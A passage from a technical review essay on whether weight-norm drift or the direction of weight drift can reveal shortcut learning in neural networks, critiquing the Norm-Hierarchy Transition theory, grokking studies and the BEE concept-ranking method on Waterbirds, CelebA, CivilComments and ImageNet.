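None of these results concerns shortcuts. Nagarajan and Kolter planted no shortcut and tested no shifted data. Generalisation here means accuracy on new data from the training distribution, where a model that follows a shortcut also does well. Such a model may have to memorise the counterexamples much as it would memorise wrong labels, which could increase the distance, but a larger dataset has a similar effect. At the rates Nagarajan and Kolter found, ten times as many correctly labelled images would increase the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. Memorising a few counterexamples can also take less movement than learning the core feature, as in the linear example from Puli and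 colleagues, where the shortcut solution had the smaller norm.

### Lazy and rich training

A short distance does not show that a network has learned the core feature either. In lazy training, a network fits its labels while its internal features stay almost fixed. In rich training, the features change substantially. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, control the regime with a single number $\gamma$. Their two-layer network computes

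$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{d}}\sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x),$$

and its learning rate is proportional to $\gamma^2$. A small $\gamma$ magnifies the output, so tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels. The gradient is proportional to $1/\gamma$, so each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\gamma^2 \times 1/\gamma = \gamma$. The output then changes by $\gamma \times 1/\gamma = 1$, in the same units. At $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, the output therefore changes about as fast as at $\gamma = 1$, while the weights move about 100,000 times less.

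The task was to decide whether two random vectors, called symbols, were the same or different. The networks trained on pairs drawn from a limited set of symbols and were tested on new ones. In the rich networks, some neurons developed the same weights for both symbols, and others developed weights with opposite signs, which cancel exactly when the symbols match. The theory predicts about 97% accuracy after training on five symbols, whatever their length, and the richest network closely matched the predictions.

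The lazy networks' weights hardly moved, and this structure never appeared. According to Tong and Pehlevan, these networks instead relied on statistical associations. For example, they could use the sum of all the numbers in a pair, which has twice the variance when the pair matches. The lazy networks needed far more training symbols, with the number growing at worst as the square of the vector length.

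A network can therefore stay very close to its starting weights without learning the intended rule. The cue it uses, a difference in variance, is still not a shortcut in the usual sense, because it also holds for new symbols and so does not disappear at test time. Tong and Pehlevan did not measure shortcut reliance, since the "spurious detail" they varied was the length of the vectors, which never predicted the label.

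More weight movement can also accompany worse performance. When networks had to decide whether two photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, showed the same kind of object, the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted. Feature learning helps modern image architectures, but fully connected networks classify images better in the lazy regime. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) attributes the fully connected result to feature learning concentrating the computation in fewer neurons, which makes predictions vary too much when an image is slightly deformed. In an idealised version with very smooth target functions on a sphere in three dimensions, the test error falls as $n^{-3}$ for lazy training and $n^{-2.5}$ for feature learning, where $n$ is the number of training points.

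### Other causes of drift

Some drift comes from the activation function and would occur with almost any labels. Shvetsov and colleagues show why for networks with ReLU units. Let $p_j$ be the input to neuron $j$ and let the vector $v_j$ describe how its output affects the network's outputs, so that $f = \sum_j v_j \max(0, p_j)$. With the squared-error loss $\tfrac12\lVert f-y\rVert^2$, the gradient for an active neuron $i$ is $v_i^\top(f-y)$. The random starting weights average to zero, so $v_i^\top y$ also averages to zero, which leaves

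$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}[v_i^\top v_j]\,\max(0,p_j).$$

The term for $j = i$ is positive, and they prove that the others are not negative. The average gradient is therefore positive whatever the labels are, and gradient descent pushes active neurons down. Beyond the first layer, the inputs come from ReLU units and are never negative, so this push makes the weights more negative.

Shvetsov and colleagues confirmed this by training a network on random inputs with random targets. The average weight still drifted below zero, even though the data had neither a core feature nor a shortcut. The drift was largest in the first iterations and then persisted. It was weaker with smoother activation functions and was disrupted by batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance across the batch.

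The size of weight drift also depends on the optimiser. Shvetsov and colleagues found that, over the first 100 steps of training on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates moved the weights in every layer faster and further. With momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, the weights moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Plain gradient descent moved them more slowly and at a nearly constant rate.

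Longer training can also increase the distance without changing any prediction. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights make it more confident and reduce the cross-entropy loss further, so without weight decay the weights can keep growing indefinitely. In one experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter controlled for this growth by stopping when 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10, whereas stopping after a fixed number of epochs does not control for it.

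Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which is usually not where they started. If the loss had no gradient, weight decay alone would shrink the weights until their distance from their initial values approached $\lVert\theta_0\rVert$. The relative distance would then be close to 1, although the network had learned nothing.

Conversely, normalisation allows weights to grow without changing the function. Doubling all the weights that feed into a batch normalisation layer doubles its inputs, but the layer then divides out the factor of two. The relative distance for those weights is 1, but the predictions stay the same. In a ReLU network without normalisation, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

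### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates reduce shortcut learning. If greater weight growth meant greater reliance on shortcuts, large learning rates should have made it worse. The team trained fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks on data with shortcuts, including coloured digits, digits paired with photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. In most experiments, they kept the learning rate constant, used no weight penalty and trained until the network fitted every training example.

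Across these datasets, raising the learning rate improved accuracy on balanced test sets or in the worst group, until training broke down. The networks' internal representations also responded more to the core feature. A large learning rate combined robustness, compressibility and use of the core feature as well as or better than changes to other settings, including batch size, momentum and penalties on the weights. Using a large learning rate together with a weight penalty sometimes gave better results than using the large learning rate alone.

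Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect partly to fast growth of the weights. The network learns the shortcut first, and rapid growth makes it very confident in its wrong answers on the counterexamples. For example, in a two-class task where 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples and the network follows the shortcut everywhere, majority examples might have a margin of $m$ and counterexamples a margin of $-m$.

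| | $m = 1$ | $m = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples' share of the loss | 10% | 95% |
| Counterexamples' share of the total pull on the weights | 7% | 79% |

In the XOR model described earlier, these opposing pulls on the shortcut balance at a margin of $\log(0.975/0.025) \approx 3.7$. If large steps carry the network past this point, the counterexamples start to push the shortcut's weight back down. With small steps, the network may settle near the balance point and memorise the counterexamples.

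As this explanation predicts, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from counterexamples. But the learning rate affects much more than weight growth, and Barsbey and colleagues describe their account as far from complete. Their explanation relies on weights growing rapidly early in training, while the network still follows the shortcut, so a large weight norm at the end of training need not mean the same thing.

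The results of Puli and colleagues conflict with those of Suhail and colleagues on whether high learning rates help. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, larger rates helped with both planted and natural shortcuts. The difference from Suhail and colleagues' result remains unexplained.

### The Norm-Hierarchy Transition

Truong and Truong make the most direct case for using the weight norm to detect shortcuts. They propose that shortcut solutions have larger norms than "structured" solutions, which use the core feature. Weight decay should then slowly move a network from the shortcut to the core feature, which they call a Norm-Hierarchy Transition. They predict that the shortcut persists under weak decay, that the network abandons it after a delay under intermediate decay, and that the network cannot learn properly under strong decay. They suggest that a steadily growing norm is a sign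 that a network has kept its shortcut.

The delay has a simple derivation. Suppose the network fits its training data with the shortcut, so that the loss has no gradient and only weight decay changes the weights. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the strength of the weight decay, and ignore the random variation between batches. Each step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-2\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t,$$

so the squared norm $V_t = \lVert\theta_t\rVert^2$ shrinks as

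$$V_t = (1-2\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,V_{\text{sc}} \approx e^{-4\eta\lambda t}\,V_{\text{sc}},$$

where $V_{\text{sc}}$ is the squared norm of the shortcut solution. The time to reach the structured solution's squared norm, $V_{\text{st}}$, is then

$$T \approx \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}.$$

Truong and Truong state this law up to a constant factor. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a tenfold difference in squared norm, the delay is about 5,800 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

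### Gaps in the derivation

The calculation gives the time at which the weights reach a certain length, but they can reach that length without the network learning a different solution. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor makes every output smaller but leaves every predicted class unchanged, so a classifier that relied on the coloured border would still do so. The small CIFAR-10 network in the preprint is close to this case, since its stated parameter count allows biases only in the final layer.

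The proof also uses the shrinking rule outside the region where it holds. By definition, every shortcut solution has a squared norm of at least $V_{\text{sc}}$. Below this value, the weights are no longer at a shortcut solution, so the assumption that the loss has no gradient need not hold. But the proof needs the norm to keep shrinking by the same rule down to $V_{\text{st}}$. Truong and Truong reply that an approximately flat loss is enough in practice. They also claim that no regularised gradient-based method can make the transition faster, but the proof simply assumes a limit on how much the norm can shrink per step.

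*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a similar process more carefully, in the limit of very weak weight decay $\lambda$. Training first fits the data. After a time of about $1/\lambda$, the weights start to move along the set of solutions that fit, in directions that reduce their norm. This supports the idea that the weights slowly shrink, but whether they come to use the core feature depends on whether the solutions that use it have a smaller norm.

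Truong and Truong contradict themselves about whether the shortcut solution has the larger norm. Their definition requires it to, and they argue that the shortcut needs large weights in a few channels. Later, to explain why training finds the shortcut first, they say that it has the smaller norm, and they repeat this when discussing language models. If that were true, the logarithm in the delay law would be negative.

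They cite norm ratios from 3 on CelebA to 37 on CIFAR-10 as evidence that the shortcut solution has the larger norm. But in their results, 37 is the ratio between the squared norms of CelebA networks trained with the weakest and strongest weight decay. This ratio shows that weight decay shrinks weights, and does not compare a shortcut solution with a structured one.

### Varying the weight decay

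The main test used the coloured-border version of CIFAR-10 at $\rho = 0.95$. Truong and Truong trained the small network with seven strengths of weight decay and measured its accuracy on clean images.

| Weight decay | Fall in squared norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.001–0.01) | less than 1% | 58–69% |
| Intermediate (0.05–0.3) | up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| Strong (0.5–1.0) | 42–64% | 26–44% |

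The theory predicts the best clean accuracy under intermediate decay, where the network should abandon the shortcut. By these numbers, weak decay did at least as well, and in some runs much better. According to a figure caption in the same preprint, clean accuracy peaks at about 58% in the intermediate regime, which is hard to reconcile with the 58–69% in the text. Four runs at a weight decay of 0.1 had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 58% and 69%.

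Truong and Truong acknowledge that the delay also failed to scale as $1/\lambda$. They attribute this to a lack of "clean norm separation", meaning that the norm does not sharply distinguish shortcut solutions from structured ones. They assign each dataset a separation score, about 1 for modular arithmetic and about 0 for Waterbirds, but give no formula for it, so nobody can use the score to predict where the theory will fail.

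Their descriptions of the norm also conflict. They report that with a weight decay of 0.1, the norm peaked and then fell in all four runs. But in their analysis of individual layers, they report that the total norm grew throughout, by 73%. The two descriptions might come from different experiments, but they give the same settings for both.

### Same norm loss, different accuracy

The best support for the theory comes from ResNet-18. Without normalisation, clean accuracy was 60.0% under weak decay, 69.8% under intermediate decay and 49.5% under strong decay, which is the predicted pattern. Truong and Truong then compared batch normalisation with group normalisation, which standardises groups of channels within each image instead of across the batch.

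| Normalisation | Weight decay | Fall in squared norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.01 | 4% | 73.9% |
| Batch | 0.1 | 66% | 78.1% |
| Batch | 1.0 | 97% | 74.7% |
| Group | 0.1 | 67% | 50.5% |

At a weight decay of 0.1, the weight norm fell by almost the same amount with both kinds of normalisation, but clean accuracy differed by 28 points. With batch normalisation, the fall in norm ranged from 4% to 97%, while clean accuracy varied by only about 4 points. The comparison of architectures used one random seed, so small differences mean little, but the 28-point gap is more than ten times the standard deviation measured on the small network.

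Truong and Truong respond that norm decay is "necessary but not sufficient" for the transition. They suggest that batch normalisation puts extra pressure on the channels that carry the shortcut, whereas group normalisation does not, but they did not measure which channels carried it. If they are right about norm decay, a falling norm cannot show that a network has abandoned its shortcut, though a norm that never falls might still show that it has not.

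Even that weaker use is doubtful. With batch normalisation and weak decay, the norm fell by only 4%, yet clean accuracy was 73.9%, higher than ResNet-18 reached at any weight decay without normalisation. This network must have learned a lot about the objects. But clean accuracy is an imperfect measure of shortcut reliance because it also rises when a network gets better at recognising objects in general. Training each architecture on images with uninformative borders would help separate lower shortcut reliance from better object recognition, but the comparison includes no such runs.

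### Natural backgrounds and faces

On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong varied the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0. The final squared norm fell from 937 to 276, but worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3%, with no clear trend.

This is a weak test of the theory itself, though. The network was small, and its worst-group accuracy was far below the 60–73% that ordinary training reached in the studies described earlier. It may never have learned to recognise the birds well at any weight decay, in which case it would have had no core feature to switch to. Truong and Truong ran three seeds at one setting. They treat the result as consistent with their theory because they had classed Waterbirds as a dataset without norm separation.

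On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as the weight decay increased.

| Weight decay | Squared norm | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20,198 | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 2,971 | 88.0% |
| 1.0 | 546 | 87.0% |

The networks with the largest norm thus performed best on the worst group. The differences are small and rest on two seeds per setting, so they do not show that a large norm helps, but they count against treating one as a warning sign. Truong and Truong nevertheless list this ordering as a confirmed prediction.

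They also suggest monitoring the final layer instead of the whole network. They argue that because a coloured border is easy to turn into a class decision, the final layer holds most of the shortcut and should lose it first. On CIFAR-10, the final layer's squared norm fell by 45% from its peak, compared with 31% for the first layer, and the ratio of the final layer's norm to the first layer's fell during training. On CelebA, the same ratio rose from 0.65 to 2.33 with stronger weight decay, and they count this as confirmation too. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the CIFAR-10 figure follows one setting over time and the CelebA figure compares different settings. But they need to specify which change in the ratio would count against their theory. They also need a comparison with networks trained without a shortcut, whose final layers might shrink in the same way.

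### Norms in grokking

Truong and Truong regard shortcut learning as the same process as grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to get new examples right. Their theory works best on the small mathematical tasks researchers usually use to study grokking, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a companion paper, reports 293 runs in which the delay between memorising and getting new examples right was inversely proportional to the weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$) and to the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$).

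Other studies find that the norm matters in grokking. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width began to generalise at similar norms, which varied by about 15%, though the activation function affected how soon they reached them. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 20 runs. In all 14 that had a clear delay, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The norm at memorisation did not predict the length of the delay (rank correlation 0.06), but the speed at which the norm fell did.

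Intervening on the weight norm gives stronger evidence than observing it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with a fixed norm still generalised, and the time this took depended exponentially on the chosen norm. The norm therefore seems to control how quickly these networks generalise, and there seems to be no single threshold they must cross. The relationship was less clear with layer normalisation, which removes most of the effect of a layer's scale on the output.

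*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that the effective learning rate matters more than the weight norm. In a normalised network, doubling the weights halves their gradient, so the same learning rate changes their direction only a quarter as much. Conversely, shrinking the weights speeds up learning. In the paper's experiments, raising the effective learning rate could trigger grokking at chosen points in training.

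Grokking does not require the weight norm to fall. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norms rose continuously. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration of the same result. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the norm of a network trained without weight decay rose both while test accuracy improved and while it later collapsed, so the direction of change could not be used to tell success from failure.

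*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) gives a case in which the smallest-norm solution only memorises the training data, and concludes that the norm cannot indicate grokking there. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a follow-up to the delay-law paper, compared networks with matched norms and found that the change just before generalisation was a drop in spectral entropy, meaning that the network's representation had become concentrated in fewer directions.

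Results from grokking may not carry over to shortcuts, because the two involve different amounts of memorisation. A network that groks memorises its whole training set before it generalises, whereas a network with a shortcut needs to memorise only the counterexamples. This adds little to the weight norm if the counterexamples are few, as in the linear example from Puli and colleagues. Weight decay might therefore favour the core feature when counterexamples are common and the shortcut when they are rare.

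## Can the direction of weight drift name a shortcut?

Two networks can drift equally far from their starting weights in different directions, so the direction may carry information that the distance lacks. But a direction in weight space usually has no obvious meaning. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a classifier whose weights they can compare directly with words. Their method, BEE, lists phrases that the trained classifier associates with each class, such as "bamboo forest" for landbirds. It extends the method in *ConceptDrift* (Păduraru, Filipescu and colleagues, 2024).

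BEE needs neither group labels nor counterexamples. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, methods based on learning speed would have no counterexamples to find, but BEE could still use the trained classifier's weights.

### Starting from the class name

BEE relies on a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns inputs into vectors called embeddings. For photographs, the team uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a lake should lie closer to the word "lake" than to "desert". They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

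Let $M(x)$ be the embedding of an input $x$, scaled to length 1. The classifier is a linear probe with one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and it predicts the class whose vector is most similar to $M(x)$. Each vector starts at the embedding of the class name:

$$w_k^{(0)} = M(\text{name of class } k).$$

Before training, the probe therefore picks the class name that best matches the image. This is zero-shot classification, the standard way to use CLIP as a classifier without training examples.

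The team then trains the weight vectors by ERM and leaves CLIP frozen. They rescale every vector to length 1 after each update, so the drift is purely a rotation. If most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, rotating the "waterbird" vector towards "water" should lower the average loss.

*ConceptDrift* predicts that on an ideal, unbiased dataset the weights would end up at the embeddings of the class names. That seems too strong. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the space, and a class name is rarely the best template for photographs of the class. The weight vectors can therefore rotate even when the dataset has no shortcuts, so evidence of a shortcut has to come from which concepts they end up near.

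### From captions to a ranked list

To find candidate concepts, a captioning model describes the training images and a keyword extractor picks out phrases from the captions. For text datasets, the phrases come from the texts themselves.

The next step uses a language model and WordNet, a database of relations between words, to remove words that name the class or a kind of it, so "bird sitting on a boat" becomes "boat". This left 294 candidates for Waterbirds, 280 for CelebA, 587 for CivilComments and 368,170 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, the team used only WordNet.

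BEE then gives each remaining concept $c$ a score for each class $k$:

$$\text{score}_k(c) = \cos(w_k, M(c)) - \min_{p \ne k}\, \cos(w_p, M(c)).$$

The first term is the concept's similarity to the trained weights of class $k$, and the second is its similarity to whichever other class it resembles least.

A cutoff rule decides how many concepts to keep. BEE sorts the scores from highest to lowest, smooths the resulting curve and compares it with a straight reference line. If $\tilde{s}_{(i)}$ is the smoothed score at rank $i$ and $\ell(i)$ is the height of the line there, the cutoff is

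$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, \lvert \tilde{s}_{(i)} - \ell(i) \rvert.$$

Suppose the smoothed scores are 0.40, 0.35, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0, and the line joins the first and last. The line's heights are 0.40, 0.32, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0, so the largest gap is 0.12, at rank 3. The rule finds the bend where high scores drop to a long flat tail, which can exist whether or not the dataset contains a shortcut.

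On Waterbirds, the highest-ranked concepts for landbirds included "forest floor" (0.056), "bamboo forest floor" (0.051) and "snowy forest" (0.045). Those for waterbirds included "swimming in the water" (0.115) and "boat in the water" (0.107). The bamboo concept matches a real feature of the dataset, whose makers pasted landbirds onto bamboo forests. The match is less surprising because the candidate concepts all came from captions describing these images.

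### Why alignment should affect predictions

*ConceptDrift* justifies the score with an inequality. For an input $x$ that contains concept $c$,

$$\cos(M(x), w_k) \ge \cos(M(x), M(c)) - \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(w_k, M(c)))}.$$

The square root is the distance between $w_k$ and $M(c)$, so weights close to a concept must also be similar to inputs close to that concept. The guarantee is weak in practice. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 to the concept, the right-hand side is positive only when the weights have a similarity above 0.955 to the concept, so the two must almost coincide.

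A direct calculation gives a better reason. If adding an object to a photograph moves its embedding by a small amount $\varepsilon$ along $M(c)$, then, ignoring the rescaling to length 1, class $k$ gains

$$\varepsilon\,\big(w_k^\top M(c) - w_p^\top M(c)\big)$$

over class $p$. With two classes, the bracket is exactly BEE's score. The step that needs testing is the assumption that adding a real object moves an image's embedding along the embedding of its name.

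### Firefighters and a peafowl

To test this, the team took a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, which classified 82.4% of the validation images correctly, and looked for concepts that were not themselves ImageNet classes. Firefighters ranked near the top for the class "fire truck". The team then used an image generator to produce 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters. Adding the firefighters reduced the model's accuracy on the peafowl from 100% to 5.3%.

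An added object can lower accuracy without being a shortcut, for example by covering the bird or making it smaller in the frame. Păduraru and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model predicted the class linked to the added concept. The model predicted that class much more often after the addition, although the class was absent from the images. Clutter alone would be unlikely to push so many errors towards one class out of a thousand. In one example, the model classified a camel pictured with a sword as a pirate ship with 67.0% confidence, against 15.1% for the camel.

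The same generated images were also given to a large set of other ImageNet classifiers, many of which had never used CLIP. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on images of peafowl, and on images of Bernese mountain dogs with and without shrimp and pasta. BEE had linked shrimp and pasta to the class "American lobster".

| Model | Peafowl alone | With firefighters | Dog alone | With shrimp and pasta |
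|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, first weights | 100% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, second weights | 100% | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 85.4% | 97.1% | 75.2% |
| RegNetY-128GF, fine-tuned | 100% | 99.6% | 54.4% | 67.8% |

The two ResNet-50 models have the same architecture but were trained with different recipes. The team tested an original and a revised set of weights for each of 24 architectures, and the revised set did better on the firefighter images every time. ImageNet alone therefore does not determine how much firefighters affect a classifier.

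The dog images show why accuracy alone is hard to interpret. The RegNet recognised the dog more often when the picture included shrimp, so the two sets of images must differ in other ways, such as the dog's pose or size. The full tables for the other classifiers give only accuracy on the correct class. A set with a neutral addition, such as gardeners beside the peafowl, would show how much of each drop in accuracy comes from adding people. The team had to check by hand that the generator had drawn what they asked for, which limited them to three scenarios.

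They also applied BEE to medical notes on chest X-rays and reported shortcuts that led to false negatives, where a classifier misses a condition the patient has. Notes suit this kind of test because an experimenter can add a phrase without changing any other word.

### Training without counterexamples

If BEE's concepts do describe what a probe relies on, discouraging the probe from using them should help on unusual images. The team removed all the counterexamples from three training sets and added a penalty for each concept $b$ that BEE had listed:

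$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(b) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[w_k^\top M(b) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j^\top M(b)\Big]^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a scaling factor from CLIP. Training treats the average over $j$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The total loss is the ordinary ERM loss plus 0.1 times the average penalty over the listed concepts.

The penalty is zero when every class's weights are equally similar to the concept. For example, if "forest" has a similarity of 0.30 to the landbird weights and 0.20 to the waterbird weights, the penalty pulls both towards 0.25. Once the similarities are equal, moving an embedding in the direction of "forest" changes both classes' outputs by the same amount and so favours neither.

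| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.2 ± 5.7% | 9.6 ± 1.0% | 18.6 ± 0.3% |
| Group DRO | 38.9 ± 5.4% | 8.1 ± 0.3% | 18.7 ± 0.4% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6 ± 2.7% | 9.4 ± 0.0% | 19.1 ± 1.6% |
| Penalty on Lg's concepts | 50.4 ± 0.1% | 8.3 ± 0.0% | not given |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9 ± 0.3% | 10.4 ± 0.5% | 31.3 ± 0.7% |

Group DRO could not help here because the groups it would normally emphasise were empty. The random concepts are a good control because they came from the same filtered list as BEE's. On Waterbirds they account for 3.4 points of the 14.7-point gain, and BEE's ranking accounts for the other 11.3. Lg, an earlier method, chooses concepts by analysing the dataset without inspecting a trained classifier. BEE's 7.5-point lead over Lg is the best evidence that the trained weights add useful information beyond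 an analysis of the data.

The CelebA result barely changed. BEE had listed no shortcut for blond hair, and for other hair colours it listed "man" along with "hat", "person" and "large". The penalty may also have failed because it acts on the direction of the word "man", while a probe can still recognise men from other directions in the image embeddings.

On CivilComments the penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but none of the benchmark's eight demographic identities appears in BEE's published lists. The concepts for offensive comments included "hypocrisy", "troll", "silly" and "hate", some of which arguably describe what makes a comment offensive. The gain shows that the penalty was useful, but it does not confirm that BEE named the shortcut.

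### Rewriting the prompts

In another test, the team used the concepts to write better prompts for CLIP's zero-shot classification. They supplemented "a photo of a waterbird" with versions such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and gave each class the score of its best-matching prompt. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.2% to 50.3%, compared with 48.1% using concepts from B2T, a method that collects keywords from misclassified validation images. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA again changed little, from 72.8% to 73.1%. On CivilComments it rose from 33.1% to 53.2%, but average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 71.0%.

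The prompts help only if they pair each class with the concepts of both classes. When landbirds appeared only in prompts about land and waterbirds only in prompts about water, worst-group accuracy dropped to 16.7%, presumably because the prompts then reinforced the shortcut. The cutoff mattered too. Keeping the top 30 concepts for each class, instead of using the bend in the curve, gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.3%.

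However, this test gives the prompts to the original CLIP model, not the trained probe. An improvement therefore shows that the concepts describe the backgrounds well, but not whether the probe learned to depend on them.

### Learned or inherited?

The team writes on its blog, bit-ml, that the drift of the class weights captures what the optimisation rewarded. But the score uses only the final weights, so it mixes what the probe learned in training with what the class name already implied.

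Suppose two classes have starting weights $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and a concept has the embedding $c = (0.8, 0.6)$. Before training, the concept's score for class A is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. If training rotates A onto the concept and leaves B unchanged, the score becomes $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, half of which was present before training.

Inherited similarity can also reverse the ranking. Take a second concept, $d = (0.96, 0.28)$, which lies close to the original class name.

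| Concept | Score before training | Score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = (0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| $d = (0.96, 0.28)$ | 0.68 | 0.66 | −0.02 |

BEE would rank $d$ first, even though class A moved slightly away from it and directly onto $c$.

Waterbirds is particularly exposed to this problem because the shortcut is part of the class name. The embedding of "waterbird" is probably closer to "water" than the embedding of "landbird" is, regardless of the images later given to the probe. "Water lily" was the second-highest concept for waterbirds. Firefighters and fire trucks also go together in ordinary language, as do bald eagles and American flags, and the flag ranked third among concepts for bald eagles.

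The results for untrained CLIP support this suspicion. Its zero-shot classifier, which has almost the same weights as the untrained probe, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% on Waterbirds and an average accuracy of 84.2%. After ERM training without counterexamples, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% and average accuracy was 72.7%. The low initial worst-group accuracy suggests that CLIP already depended somewhat on the background, though the prompt may instead suit one group of birds badly. If the team calculated both averages in the same way, the 11.5-point fall in average accuracy suggests that training increased this dependence.

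In one experiment, *ConceptDrift* replaces its usual score with the measure that comes closest to weight drift, which is the concept's similarity to the final weights of a class minus its similarity to the starting weights of the same class. This measure did worse in the prompt test. Worst-group accuracy was 48.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 55.3% for the usual score, and 60.9% compared with 63.5% on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts.

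That comparison changed two things at once, since the alternative score also dropped the comparison between classes. The prompt test may favour inherited concepts as well, because it measures what helps the original CLIP model. A cleaner measure would subtract the whole starting score from the whole final score:

$$\Delta\text{score}_k(c) = \text{score}_k^{\text{final}}(c) - \text{score}_k^{\text{start}}(c).$$

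In the example above, this gives 0.20 for $c$ and −0.02 for $d$, which matches the direction in which A moved.

The BEE paper's appendices vary the cutoff, the language model used for filtering and the treatment of the gap between text and image embeddings. They include no ranking from untrained weights and no runs from a different initialisation. Both checks would take little compute, and the first requires no training. The second matters because training can stop while a probe's weights still depend heavily on their initialisation. *ConceptDrift* used a learning rate of 0.0001 and stopped training according to validation accuracy, so the final weights may still reflect much of the class name used to initialise them.

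### A weak test of uniqueness

The blog describes a suspicious concept as one "uniquely aligned" with a class, and gives a formula that fits the description:

$$\text{spur}(k,c) = \cos(w_k, M(c)) - \max_{j\ne k}\,\cos(w_j, M(c)).$$

This subtracts the highest similarity among the other classes, so a positive value means that class $k$ is closer to the concept than every other class is. The papers subtract the lowest similarity instead, so a positive score means only that class $k$ is closer to the concept than at least one other class is. *ConceptDrift* presents this as intended, but it does not establish that the concept is unique to class $k$.

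For two classes, the formulas are identical. With three classes and similarities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05, the papers' formula gives the first two classes a score of 0.25 each, and the blog's gives both zero. At least one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes nearly always has little to do with the concept, so the papers' formula gives a high score to almost any class that is somewhat related to it.

The published ImageNet rankings contain such cases. "Crochet blanket" scores 0.342 for "doormat" and 0.225 for "crossword". Both scores subtract the same lowest similarity, so the concept must be about 0.117 more similar to the doormat weights than to the crossword weights. Under the blog's formula, "crochet blanket" would score −0.117 or lower for "crossword". "Markers", "stylus" and "crayons" also appear in the lists for both "ballpoint pen" and "eraser".

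A concept shared by several classes may still be a shortcut. Crayons, for example, could push a classifier towards "eraser" and "ballpoint pen" over all other classes. The blog's formula would miss some of these shared shortcuts. But a developer cannot use the papers' formula to determine which of the two closest candidate classes a concept will favour.

The method has a different weakness in two-class problems, where a score of zero may not mean that a word is neutral. On CelebA, "man" scored 0.123 for hair that is not blond, but so did "large", and "close" scored 0.121. Such similar scores for unrelated words suggest that the weights for this class are closer to text in general. The relevant measure for gender is the difference between the scores for "man" and "woman", which a positive score for "man" alone does not give. The same offset might explain why BEE found nothing for blond hair,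 where *ConceptDrift* had listed "woman" and "girl". Păduraru and colleagues consider the empty list appropriate, arguing that feminine features did not incline the model towards either class.

### What the filter lets through

BEE cannot determine from the weights which concepts define a class, so it relies on the filter to do this. On ImageNet, the filter made some visible mistakes. The top concepts for "bald eagle" were "osprey flying" and "osprey". Ospreys are also large birds of prey, so similarity to them probably reflects the shape and plumage that a good eagle classifier should use. The list for "coffeemaker" included "stovetop maker", which looks like the class name with "coffee" deleted, and the list for "doormat" included "floor with a welcome". The first concept for "ballpoint pen" was "wearing a pilot". Pilot is also a brand of pen, so the association may have come from CLIP's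 text encoder alone.

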